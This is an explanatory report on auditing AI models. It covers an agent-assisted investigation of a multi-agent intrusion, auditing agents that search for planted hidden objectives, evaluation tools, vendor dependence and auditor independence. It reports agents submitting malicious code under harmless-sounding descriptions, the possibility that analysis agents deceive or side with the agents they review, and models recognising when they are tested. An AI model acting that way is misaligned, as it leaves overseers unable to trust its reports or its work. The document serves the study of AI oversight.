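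The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out changing the model's instructions and running it again to see whether it still misbehaved. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

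On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to around 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the models had exchanged. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish them.

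The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. OpenAI raised the processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The work used about $400,000 of free credits, or roughly $22,000 per investigator for each day on site.

The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could not check all of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says the investigation would have been infeasible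 in six days without the agents.

People contributed most by devising checks with clear answers. To find out whether the transcripts were reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. They also reconstructed the times of individual actions and compared the results with 20 exact times from OpenAI's records.

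More time also helped. The investigators thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project until the third visit, when they learned it was part of an agent's name.

Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", and METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. The estimates of how many agents took part are more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were thinking. The estimates are based on records that the investigators tested, whereas other agents often chose and summarised the examples used in the accounts, and people could not always read enough of the transcript to verify them.

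### How much of an audit agents can do

Agents are most useful where their work is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* says that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as rebuilding an existing program. They do much worse when a task requires strategic judgement or anticipating an adversary. An audit team could let agents build its testing software but still need people to work out how a model might evade the test.

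Researchers plant secrets in models to measure how well agents can investigate on their own. In July 2025, Anthropic tested an auditing agent on a model with a hidden objective. The agent found the objective in 13% of its investigations, and the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many investigations. In the *AuditBench* experiments of 2026, the agent succeeded in 58% of its attempts with the best tool. The Anthropic and *AuditBench* results are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models, secrets and tools.

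The *AuditBench* figure is also less impressive for a team that has to act on the findings, because an investigation counted as a success if one of up to ten guesses was correct. If the agent used all ten guesses every time, 100 investigations would produce 1,000 suspicions, of which about 58 would be right. Some of the others might describe real faults that nobody had planted, but a person would have to check them to find out. In 42 of the 100 investigations, the agent would miss the planted behaviour.

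Repeating the investigation helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 58% chance of success, would find the behaviour 93% of the time. But an agent that overlooks one kind of behaviour will probably overlook it again. For example, when the agent relied on ordinary conversation, it detected the model's scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts.

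METR has also compared the costs of agents and people, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run for the same task. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that even the best agents were cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300.

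That task is engineering research rather than auditing, METR calls its estimate of the cost of human work very uncertain, and developers have since released stronger models. But the pattern is relevant to audits, because difficult audit questions also tend to need long, expensive investigations. A team that had not checked for false gains would also have reported progress where there was none.

Checking limits how far agents can multiply a small team. Let *a* be the share of the original work that agents take over, and let *c* be the time people spend checking the agents, as a share of the original working time. The team then works faster by a factor of

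S = 1 ÷ (1 − a + c)

Suppose an audit takes 100 hours, 80 of them spent reading transcripts. If agents did all the reading and nobody had to check it, the team would finish in 20 hours, five times as fast. If checking took 20 hours, the team would finish in 40, two and a half times as fast. If checking took 80 hours, the team would save no time. The Hugging Face investigators were faster than this example might suggest, partly because they accepted much of the work without checking it.

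A team can save time by checking a random sample of the agents' findings. If it checks 60 and all are correct, it can be 95% confident that no more than about one in 20 of the rest is wrong. This check doesn't measure what the agents missed. To estimate that, the team could plant known cases among the transcripts, such as 50 conversations in which an assistant denies a fee, and count how many the agents report. The bank could do this easily, since its staff can write convincing examples. An investigator looking for a new kind of misconduct would not know what to plant.

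Agents therefore let a small team cover far more material than it could read on its own, which can make possible an investigation that would not otherwise happen. They do not yet let a small team do a large team's work to the same standard.

### Agents supplied by the company under audit

In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the company under investigation. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on this model. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberate deception by its analysis agents. It noticed no specific case of lying, but it was not confident that it would have detected one.

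A more visible problem was bias. METR found that the agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the episode, it said the first analysis might have exaggerated, because other agents had approved the action. Having one copy of a model review another is a poor safeguard when both have the same bias.

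The investigators also depended on OpenAI to switch off its cybersecurity misuse filters, which initially interfered with the analysis. An evaluator with a less cooperative supplier could lose days of a short visit to the same problem. An evaluator that relies on a developer's free credits is also in a weaker position when it needs $400,000 worth in under a week.

Using another developer's model would avoid the most direct conflict of interest. But the developer under audit is unlikely to send its transcripts to a competitor, and the competitor's model may share some of the same faults. An open-weight model can run on a machine inside the developer's offices, so the transcripts never leave. It would be somewhat less capable than the best closed models, and the evaluator would have to set it up before the visit and test it on planted cases.

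The evaluator could also give both the developer's model and an open-weight model the same random sample of transcripts, and have people read every case where the two disagree. People should also read some of the cases where the models agree, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

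## Tools, and dependence on those who supply them

The Hugging Face investigators relied on OpenAI's own model to read its transcripts. Most of the other software auditors use is free, and they can run it on their own machines. They still depend on the people who maintain it, and many audits also use a paid service. How much this dependence matters depends on what each tool does and how hard it would be to replace.

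### The tools by job

| Job | Tool | Who maintains or sells it |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, with Meridian Labs |
| Supplying ready-made tests | Inspect Evals | Generality Labs |
| Probing behaviour automatically | Petri | Meridian Labs, since May 2026 |
| Studying one behaviour in depth | Bloom | Anthropic created it, and Petri 3.0 now includes it |
| Reading transcripts | Docent, Scout | Transluce (Docent), Meridian Labs (Scout) |
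| Reading and changing activations | TransformerLens, NNsight | Volunteers (TransformerLens), the NDIF team (NNsight) |
| Looking up features | Neuronpedia | Its founder, Johnny Lin, and other contributors |
| Tracing how features interact | Circuit-tracing libraries | Researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and others |
| Interpretability as a paid service | Ember | Goodfire |

Inspect does the routine work of an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation lists built-in parts for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding multi-turn conversations and having another model grade the results. The bank from the earlier examples would supply a dataset of loan terms and customer questions. It would also write a solver that turns each case into a conversation with the assistant and a scorer that compares the replies with the loan terms. Inspect runs every case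 and saves the transcripts and scores in a log that the testers can browse. They can run the same test on another model by changing one setting.

The bank could also use tests from Inspect Evals, a public collection. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, says in *inspect-evals 0.30.0* that it maintains the collection, which began in 2024 with contributions from the UK institute and others. These tests are useful for comparing models, but none contains the bank's loan terms.

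Petri needs less preparation because a language model writes the conversations. The tester describes a situation, an "auditor" model writes each of the customer's messages in turn, and the model under test replies. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Bloom examines one chosen behaviour much more thoroughly, so the bank might use Petri to look for unexpected faults and Bloom to study false statements about fees.

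Models can often distinguish Petri's conversations from real ones. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added measures against this, along with 70 scenarios. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which runs the tests with the system prompt and surrounding software the model has in real use. The bank wrote its assistant's system prompt, so it could set up Dish without the developer's help.

In May, Anthropic handed its AI test tool Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Until then, Anthropic had controlled a tool that compared its own models with its competitors'. Petri's scenarios are still public and may end up in a model's training data, so a serious evaluator also needs private ones.

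Docent lets users search the transcripts by asking questions in ordinary language, such as where the assistant denied a fee. A language model searches the whole collection and points to passages. Scout, the subject of Meridian Labs' *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents*, is similar and works with Inspect's logs. Both tools depend on the accuracy of the language model that reads the transcripts.

The interpretability tools require access to activations. TransformerLens uses the same names for activations across many open-weight models, so researchers can reuse code from one model on another, but somebody has to add support for each new architecture. NNsight works on models as their developers published them, either on the user's machine or on NDIF's servers. On the Neuronpedia website, people can look up the features of published sparse autoencoders, read passages that activate them and try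 turning them up or down.

Circuit-tracing libraries show how features affect one another. They replace parts of the model with a stand-in made of readable features, then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the reply. They present the results as a diagram, which the bank's researchers might use to trace a denial back to features for the loan terms or for what the customer hoped to hear. Each diagram explains only one prompt, and the stand-in does not reproduce the model exactly.

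Goodfire launched Ember in 2024 as a hosted service for open-weight models. Customers could search for features and adjust them without training an autoencoder or renting a GPU.

### What free software leaves undone

METR relies heavily on Inspect for its evaluations but has built its own platform on top of it to run them in the cloud, as UK AISI reports. METR has published that platform too, so others can start from it. They would still have to write their scenarios, create isolated environments where agents can act safely, control who sees the secret questions, and store the results.

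They would also have to find out how often the judge model is wrong. Let q be the share of conversations that the judge flags, s the share of real lies it catches, and f the share of honest conversations it flags by mistake. The true rate of lying is then

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose the judge flags 2% of the bank's conversations, catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. The true rate of lying is then about 1.1%, little more than half the share flagged. To measure the rate of wrong flags, the bank's staff have to read and label conversations by hand. If they label 500 honest ones and the judge wrongly flags five, that rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3% and 2.3%, which would put the true rate of lying anywhere from zero to about 1.9%. A useful estimate would take several thousand labelled conversations, which no free package includes.

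Updates also create work. Meridian Labs lists several functions it removed from Petri during the 3.0 releases, and Petri now requires version 0.3.211 of Inspect or later. An evaluator whose software uses one of the removed functions has to rewrite it or stay on the old version of Petri, which may get no more fixes. For a team of three or four people, keeping up with several such tools could easily take a noticeable part of someone's week.

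### Four tests of vendor dependence

An organisation depends on a supplier to the extent that its work stops, changes or costs more when the supplier changes its terms. It can judge this dependence by asking whether the supplier can withdraw the service, change it unnoticed, raise its price, or see what the organisation is investigating. The last matters because a developer that learns what an evaluator is looking for can prepare for it.

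| Can the supplier ... | Open-source tool | Commercial platform | Developer's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| withdraw it? | No, but it can stop maintaining it | Yes, within the contract | Yes, within the contract |
| change it unnoticed? | No, if the user keeps a fixed version | Yes, if it runs on the supplier's machines | Yes |
| raise its price? | Not for versions already released | Yes, usually at renewal | Yes |
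| see the investigation? | No, if it runs on the user's machine | Usually | Yes, and it may be the company under audit |

Inspect does well on all four tests. The UK AI Security Institute's package listing, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), shows that Inspect is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and alter the software. If the institute lost its funding, users could keep their version and repair it themselves.

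Maintenance of these tools may depend on very few people, so users could lose it. PyPI, the public registry of Python software, lists 15 packages under the account of JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and founded Meridian Labs. They include Inspect, Inspect Evals, Scout and the Petri add-ons for Bloom and Dish. Other people may also have the right to publish new versions, but his departure could still slow work on most of these tools at once, and someone who stole his password might be able to add harmful code to all of them. Users can reduce the risk of harmful code by installing a fixed version and checking each update before they adopt it.

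Open-source projects can also limit outsiders' influence. Inspect Evals accepts changes only from people it has already approved, and asks anyone else who finds a fault to upload logs that show it. An evaluator with confidential results could not upload those logs and would have to fix its own copy instead.

Running Inspect locally keeps the test secret only if the model also runs locally. When the bank tests its current assistant, the developer receives every prompt.

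The supplier of a commercial platform usually isn't the company under audit, which is an advantage, but the two may do business with each other. Goodfire, for instance, also works for OpenAI, so an evaluator of OpenAI would want to know who at Goodfire can see the evaluator's queries. If the platform's software runs on the customer's own machines, the supplier sees much less and can't change the software without the customer's help.

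The developer's interface is the weakest of the three because the developer controls both the model and the conditions of the test. An unnoticed change can be more damaging than a withdrawal because nobody knows the results have become unreliable. Suppose the bank's judge is a closed model, and an update raises its false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. The share of flagged conversations would rise from 2% to 3%, and the bank might conclude that its assistant had become more dishonest when only the judge had changed. The bank could catch this by having the judge regrade the same labelled conversations every week.

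### When someone else can end the supply

Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers, was offering OpenAI's models under a custom contract when SpaceX bought it in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to end the contract on 12 November and would supply no new models in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken contracts with OpenAI before.

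Users of Cursor, now called Grok Build, were the most exposed. They had no say in the contract and had 76 days to find an alternative. They didn't end up needing one, because OpenAI extended their access on 12 November without naming a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the agreement covers the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and adds protections on how people may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind, so the case is weak evidence of how often suppliers carry out such threats.

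Cursor's users depended on OpenAI as well as on Cursor. A deployer that gets its assistant through a software company likewise depends on that company's supplier, and may not know which contract its access depends on. For an evaluator, losing new models would have been worse than losing old ones, because evaluators mostly need the newest. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it said it would withhold future models from Cursor.

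IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that developers could get around the problem by continuing to use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to OpenAI. This replaces the intermediary's contract with a direct one, but the customer still depends on OpenAI.

People can use open-weight models without the developer's interface, but most still need a place to download them. NVIDIA agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, the main place to get them, for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the platform to share over three million models and 500,000 datasets. NVIDIA promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and will not require NVIDIA's chips. Gizmodo pointed out that Hugging Face's strength came from its neutrality, and that its users may be uneasy about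 an owner with so much at stake.

NVIDIA expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a basic channel for distributing AI. An evaluator that has already downloaded a model will still have its copy whatever happens. But it will need other models later, and the platform's owner could change the terms for downloading them or see which ones the evaluator downloads.

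The Justice Department has also looked at NVIDIA's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. NVIDIA has promised continued open access there too. If NVIDIA keeps both promises, researchers lose nothing. Still, a university that had avoided closed models could end up relying on one company for its processors, the software that runs its cluster and the website where it finds its models.

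Developers also withdraw models without any dispute, because newer ones have replaced them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although programmers could at first still use it through the paid interface. Once a version is fully withdrawn, nobody outside the developer can repeat a test on it. If the bank finds more false statements this year than last, but has also rewritten its scenarios, it can tell whether the model or the scenarios caused the increase only by running the new scenarios on last year's version. This problem was worse for the Hugging Face investigators, because OpenAI had locked away the main model before they arrived.

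### Several developers, one tester

Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests models for cybersecurity risks before developers release them. In 2026, one of its test environments had internet access that neither Irregular nor its customers had intended. Over seven weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each reported incidents that resulted from this. To news readers, it looked as if four companies had separately lost control of their models.

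Irregular has since confirmed that all four reports concern the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, therefore argues that the episode is largely about supplier management, not what the models can do. That seems right as an explanation of why it happened at four companies in the same year. Because the reports concern a single fault, they are also not four independent pieces of evidence.

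The developers depended on Irregular to set up the tests properly and notice any problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic reviewed its own records in July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and told Irregular four days later. Constantin reports that Irregular informed the developers concerned in late July. A customer that kept no transcripts would have had to rely on Irregular's account of what had happened in its tests.

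The public had even less information. Irregular says it waited for its customers' statements before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes. The Record noted that the account did not give the total number of incidents.

Spot checks would probably not have caught the fault. Anthropic found six problem runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, so someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A customer would do better to test beforehand whether the environment can reach the internet, and to monitor its network traffic with software. Anthropic lists both checks among the measures that could have helped.

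The repair created another form of dependence. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them. The precaution was sensible, but Irregular considers some controlled access necessary for realistic tests. Scores from before and after the change may therefore not be comparable, and a customer tracking a model's progress over the year would have to adjust for its supplier's decision.

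### Why organisations still buy

This doesn't mean the developers should have built all their tests themselves. In-house testing can also fail, as OpenAI's did in the separate Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has far more engineers than any outside evaluator, but it still buys from partners because they offer a wider range of environments than it could build alone. It also values having outsiders assess its models.

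Speed is the most obvious attraction. Irregular typically returns results within 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, after running at least thousands of simulations on several models. An evaluator with a week to examine a model could not build a comparable set of tests in that time. But a customer in such a hurry has little chance to check the set-up, and a check could find errors like the misunderstanding about internet access.

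A supplier also spreads the cost of maintenance across its clients. Tests go out of date in ways that an occasional user would not expect. For example, someone may register a website under the name of a fictional company in a scenario, so Irregular now plans to check for this before each run. If four clients use the same scenario, one check serves all of them. A supplier can spread the cost of monitoring in the same way. Ordinary security software flags most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test, so evaluators need software that can tell permitted actions from dangerous ones. Few of them run enough of these tests to justify developing it alone.

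Working for several clients should also teach a supplier about problems that each client sees only once. But the supplier can spread its own mistakes to all of them. Even experienced suppliers are unsure what good practice now requires. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that following every best practice may no longer be enough, because the field probably needs new ones.

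### Remedies short of building

An organisation can keep its results in open formats, which other programs can read. Inspect, for example, can save its logs as ordinary text files, so a team that moves to another tool can keep its transcripts and scores. Interpretability results are harder to move. A note that feature 48,211 was active when the assistant denied a fee can't be interpreted without the dictionary that contains the feature, and a commercial supplier may not hand over that dictionary. Open formats also don't help an organisation keep using a service if the supplier stops running it.

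Archiving an open-weight model with 70 billion weights (140 GB) costs about $2 a month at the Nebius storage prices used earlier. The evaluator should also keep the exact software versions, since the same weights can give slightly different results under different software. With a closed model, the evaluator can archive only the prompts, replies and any output probabilities it received. These records show how the model responded at the time, but nobody can use them to test how it would respond to new prompts. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't guarantee that outsiders will be able to use them.

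A second supplier helps when its product can replace the first. Hours after OpenAI announced its plan to leave Cursor, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude there, according to The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). A programmer can switch from one model to the other within minutes. An evaluator can also switch the model that grades its transcripts this quickly, if it has measured both models' error rates. But an evaluator whose job is to examine Astra can't examine Claude instead. Another cloud company might also offer Astra, but OpenAI would still decide what that company may sell.

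Two suppliers may also share a weakness because they rely on the same tool or contractor. Two testing firms that build on Inspect would inherit any bug in it, and four developers that seemed to test their models separately had all hired Irregular. A customer should therefore ask its suppliers what they depend on.

Contract terms can deal with each of the four tests. The bank could ask for:

- notice of withdrawal that is longer than the time it needs to switch
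- a fixed model version for the length of the test, and notice of any change to its safeguards
- a limit on price rises at renewal
- a ban on using its prompts for training or showing them to the team that built the model
- a written description of the test set-up, and prompt notice of any incident that might affect its results

Whether 76 days' notice is enough depends on the customer. It was ample for programmers who could choose another model from the same menu, but an evaluator who had to label new conversations, measure a new judge and repeat last year's tests could need longer. The customer should also check the contract's terms on a change of ownership and on what happens if the supplier loses a contract with its own supplier.

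Both sides of the Irregular case are now moving in this direction. Irregular plans to document the set-up and assumptions of each test with its customers, and Anthropic promises more rigorous checks on its suppliers. Large customers can insist on such terms, but a small non-profit usually has to accept the standard ones. Even a good contract can only compensate the customer after a supplier breaks its promise. If that happens in the week before a release, the money will not make up for the missed test, and a bankrupt supplier may pay nothing.

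Researchers also need protection from the terms they have already accepted. Many safety tests involve getting a model to do what its terms of service forbid, so a developer could close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to take either step against people who test in good faith and report faults responsibly. This would matter most to university researchers, who often have only the standard customer contract. It would not oblige the developer to keep old versions of a model available, provide activations or stop reading researchers' prompts. Someone would also have to decide what counts as good faith, and if the developer decides, researchers would still be at risk when their findings embarrass it.

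## Independence from the company under audit

A safe harbour would protect researchers who report faults, but it would not help a reader decide whether to believe a report of no faults. If the developer of the bank's assistant sends the bank a favourable outside audit, the bank needs to know how much the developer influenced the conclusion.

### Four parts of independence

An auditor can depend on the company under audit in four separate ways, and few auditors avoid all of them. The auditor may depend on the company for money, including fees, shares and the hope of future work, or for the machines, tools and models it works with. The company may also choose the auditor's questions or control what the auditor publishes.

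A developer's own audit team has the tools and the access, but the company's managers pay the team, can narrow its questions and decide whether anyone outside sees the findings. Some companies shield the team from the people who build the products. Brundage and colleagues think this alone is not enough to make the team's conclusions credible to outsiders.

METR takes no fees and, according to NPR, chooses its own research methods. But it acknowledges on its home page that the free access and tokens it gets from developers also support its general research and engineering. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

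The choice of questions can matter as much as the answers. METR's summary covers whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and explicitly leaves out whether the model follows its intended goals. The bank can't learn anything about deception from an honest report on the first question. A developer that chose the questions could therefore get a favourable report without influencing the answers.

A university group that studies an open-weight model with its own grant and computers can be independent in all four respects, because it needs nothing from the developer. However, it cannot audit a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

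Independence also depends on which company is under audit. The bank pays its own testers, so they are financially independent of the developer, and they can choose their questions and report freely to their managers. But when they check the instructions that the bank wrote for its assistant, they are an in-house team with the usual conflict of interest. A bank that has already announced its new assistant may not welcome advice to withdraw it.

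### Why a payer might get the verdict it wants

The argument against letting a company pay its own auditor has five premises:

1. The company prefers a favourable report.
2. The auditor wants the company to hire it again.
3. The company is free to hire somebody else.
4. The auditor can soften its findings without writing anything plainly false.
5. The auditor expects to gain more from leniency than it would lose if somebody exposed it.

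A developer would rather learn of a fault from an auditor than from its customers, but a private report is enough for that. A published report also reaches customers, regulators and investors, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that the developers are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings.

Auditors have a lot of room to soften their findings on AI models. If the bank's assistant suspected it was being tested in hundreds of conversations, an auditor could report this in the first paragraph or in an appendix, and the report would be accurate either way.

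The last premise is a comparison of two expected values. Let V be the value of future work and r the amount by which a lenient report raises the chance of getting it. Let L be the loss if somebody exposes the leniency and d the chance of that happening. Leniency pays if

r × V > d × L

Suppose future contracts are worth $1 million to an evaluator, and a lenient report raises its chance of getting them from 50% to 90%. The expected gain is $400,000. If the chance of exposure is 5%, being exposed would have to cost the evaluator more than $8 million to outweigh that gain. A large accounting firm could lose that much in a lawsuit. A small evaluator might not have $8 million to lose, although a scandal could put it out of business.

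Reports can become more lenient even if nobody makes this calculation and every auditor writes what it believes. Auditors differ in how strict they are, so if companies keep hiring the more lenient ones, the average report becomes more lenient.

Refusing fees removes only one of an auditor's incentives. Others include continued access to non-public models and the prospect of a job. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), one of the evaluators on a METR assessment of Anthropic in November was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

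### What happened when somebody else paid

Advocates of reform often cite Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. The case shows that a conflict of interest can ruin an audit, but not how often this happens or whether having someone else pay the auditor would have prevented it.

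Credit rating is a better comparison, because two agencies once charged different people for the same service. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging the companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in bonds where the agency had the strongest incentive to inflate ratings, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

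The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat required many factories to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions. Under this existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

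The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and kept the existing audit system for one. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

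Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Auditors paid by the company might do nearly as well if somebody checked their work often enough, and auditors on a public salary might still do poor work if nobody checked it.

An AI audit is also harder to check than a measurement of chimney emissions. A second team could rerun the same prompts on the same version of the model, which would expose invented or selectively reported results. But two honest teams might still disagree about whether a reply was deceptive, whereas two technicians with working instruments should get about the same emissions reading. This gives AI auditors more room to be lenient than the auditors in Gujarat had.

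Random assignment would be difficult to copy. The state could make factories accept the auditor they were given, but a developer that submits to audits voluntarily can refuse. Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. There are a few dozen evaluators in the world, and only two or three might be qualified to test a model's knowledge of biology.

Many AI evaluators took up this work because they worry about AI, and they depend on their reputations more than a local pollution auditor does, so they are less likely to write a deliberately false report. However, people who fear dangerous AI may also read ambiguous results as alarming, and changing who pays them would not correct that. The evidence from bonds and factories is therefore good reason to expect some bias when a developer chooses and pays its auditor, but we can't use it to estimate how large the bias would be.

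### Ways to pay for an audit

The quickest way to get an audit started is for the company under audit to pay the auditor directly. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic, and that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

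In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint business group to help firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. One part of Accenture therefore earns money when companies adopt Claude, while another tests whether Claude is safe. A damaging report could cost Accenture sales as well as the evaluation contract. Its position is closer to Arthur Andersen's at Enron than to that of an auditor who only collects a fee. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict.

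Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, while most specialist evaluators could not survive losing a client that size. It also has a reason to judge models honestly, because its clients would blame it for recommending one that later failed them. A strict separation between Faculty and the consultants who promote Claude would help, but outsiders would need to be able to verify that separation.

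An auditor funded by donations doesn't need to charge the developer a fee. AFP reports that Anthropic was discussing a role for METR in which METR would use its own funds. METR could probably do without the free tokens too. It used $400,000 of credits in the Hugging Face investigation, about 0.6% of the $71 million in donations it had raised by August. Paying for tokens would remove a favour that METR might feel obliged to return, though it would still need OpenAI's permission to use so many at once.

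Donors can have conflicts of interest too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links between evaluators, charities associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good) and billionaires who have invested in AI companies. He asks how people would regard oil-company evaluators with the same links to BP and Shell. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

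Neither critic has shown that these ties changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says he is concerned about the structure and how it looks to the public, not what individuals intend. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a mild report on Claude and a harsh one on a competitor, while a donor who fears AI might prefer harsh reports on both. An evaluator can reduce the problem by publishing its donors' known holdings in AI companies and by raising money from people with different interests.

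Under a levy, every developer would pay into a common fund and someone other than the developers would choose the auditors, an arrangement close to the Gujarat reform. A developer would still pay, but it could not punish an auditor by withholding the next fee. Brundage and colleagues guess that the most thorough audits would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million per company, auditing six developers would cost $30 million a year, or 15% of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in embedded evaluation. Cost is therefore a weak objection to a levy. Control of the fund is a greater difficulty, because developers acting together could still press for a small levy and lenient auditors.

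Industrial companies have set up something similar before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection bodies, which now certify products such as cars and medical devices. The insurance was probably important because an insurer that passes a faulty boiler has to pay when it explodes, so it has a reason to inspect accurately. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude and to require developers that sell to the government to be insured. However, insurers would find AI risks much harder to price than boiler risks because there are few past losses to learn from.

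A publicly funded auditor, such as the UK AI Security Institute, does not depend on the developer for money. But a government may want its own country's developers to succeed, or may be a large customer of theirs, and a minister can cut the auditor's budget as easily as a client can end a contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence.

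### The evaluators' letter and its critics

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories of the letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and Meridian Labs.

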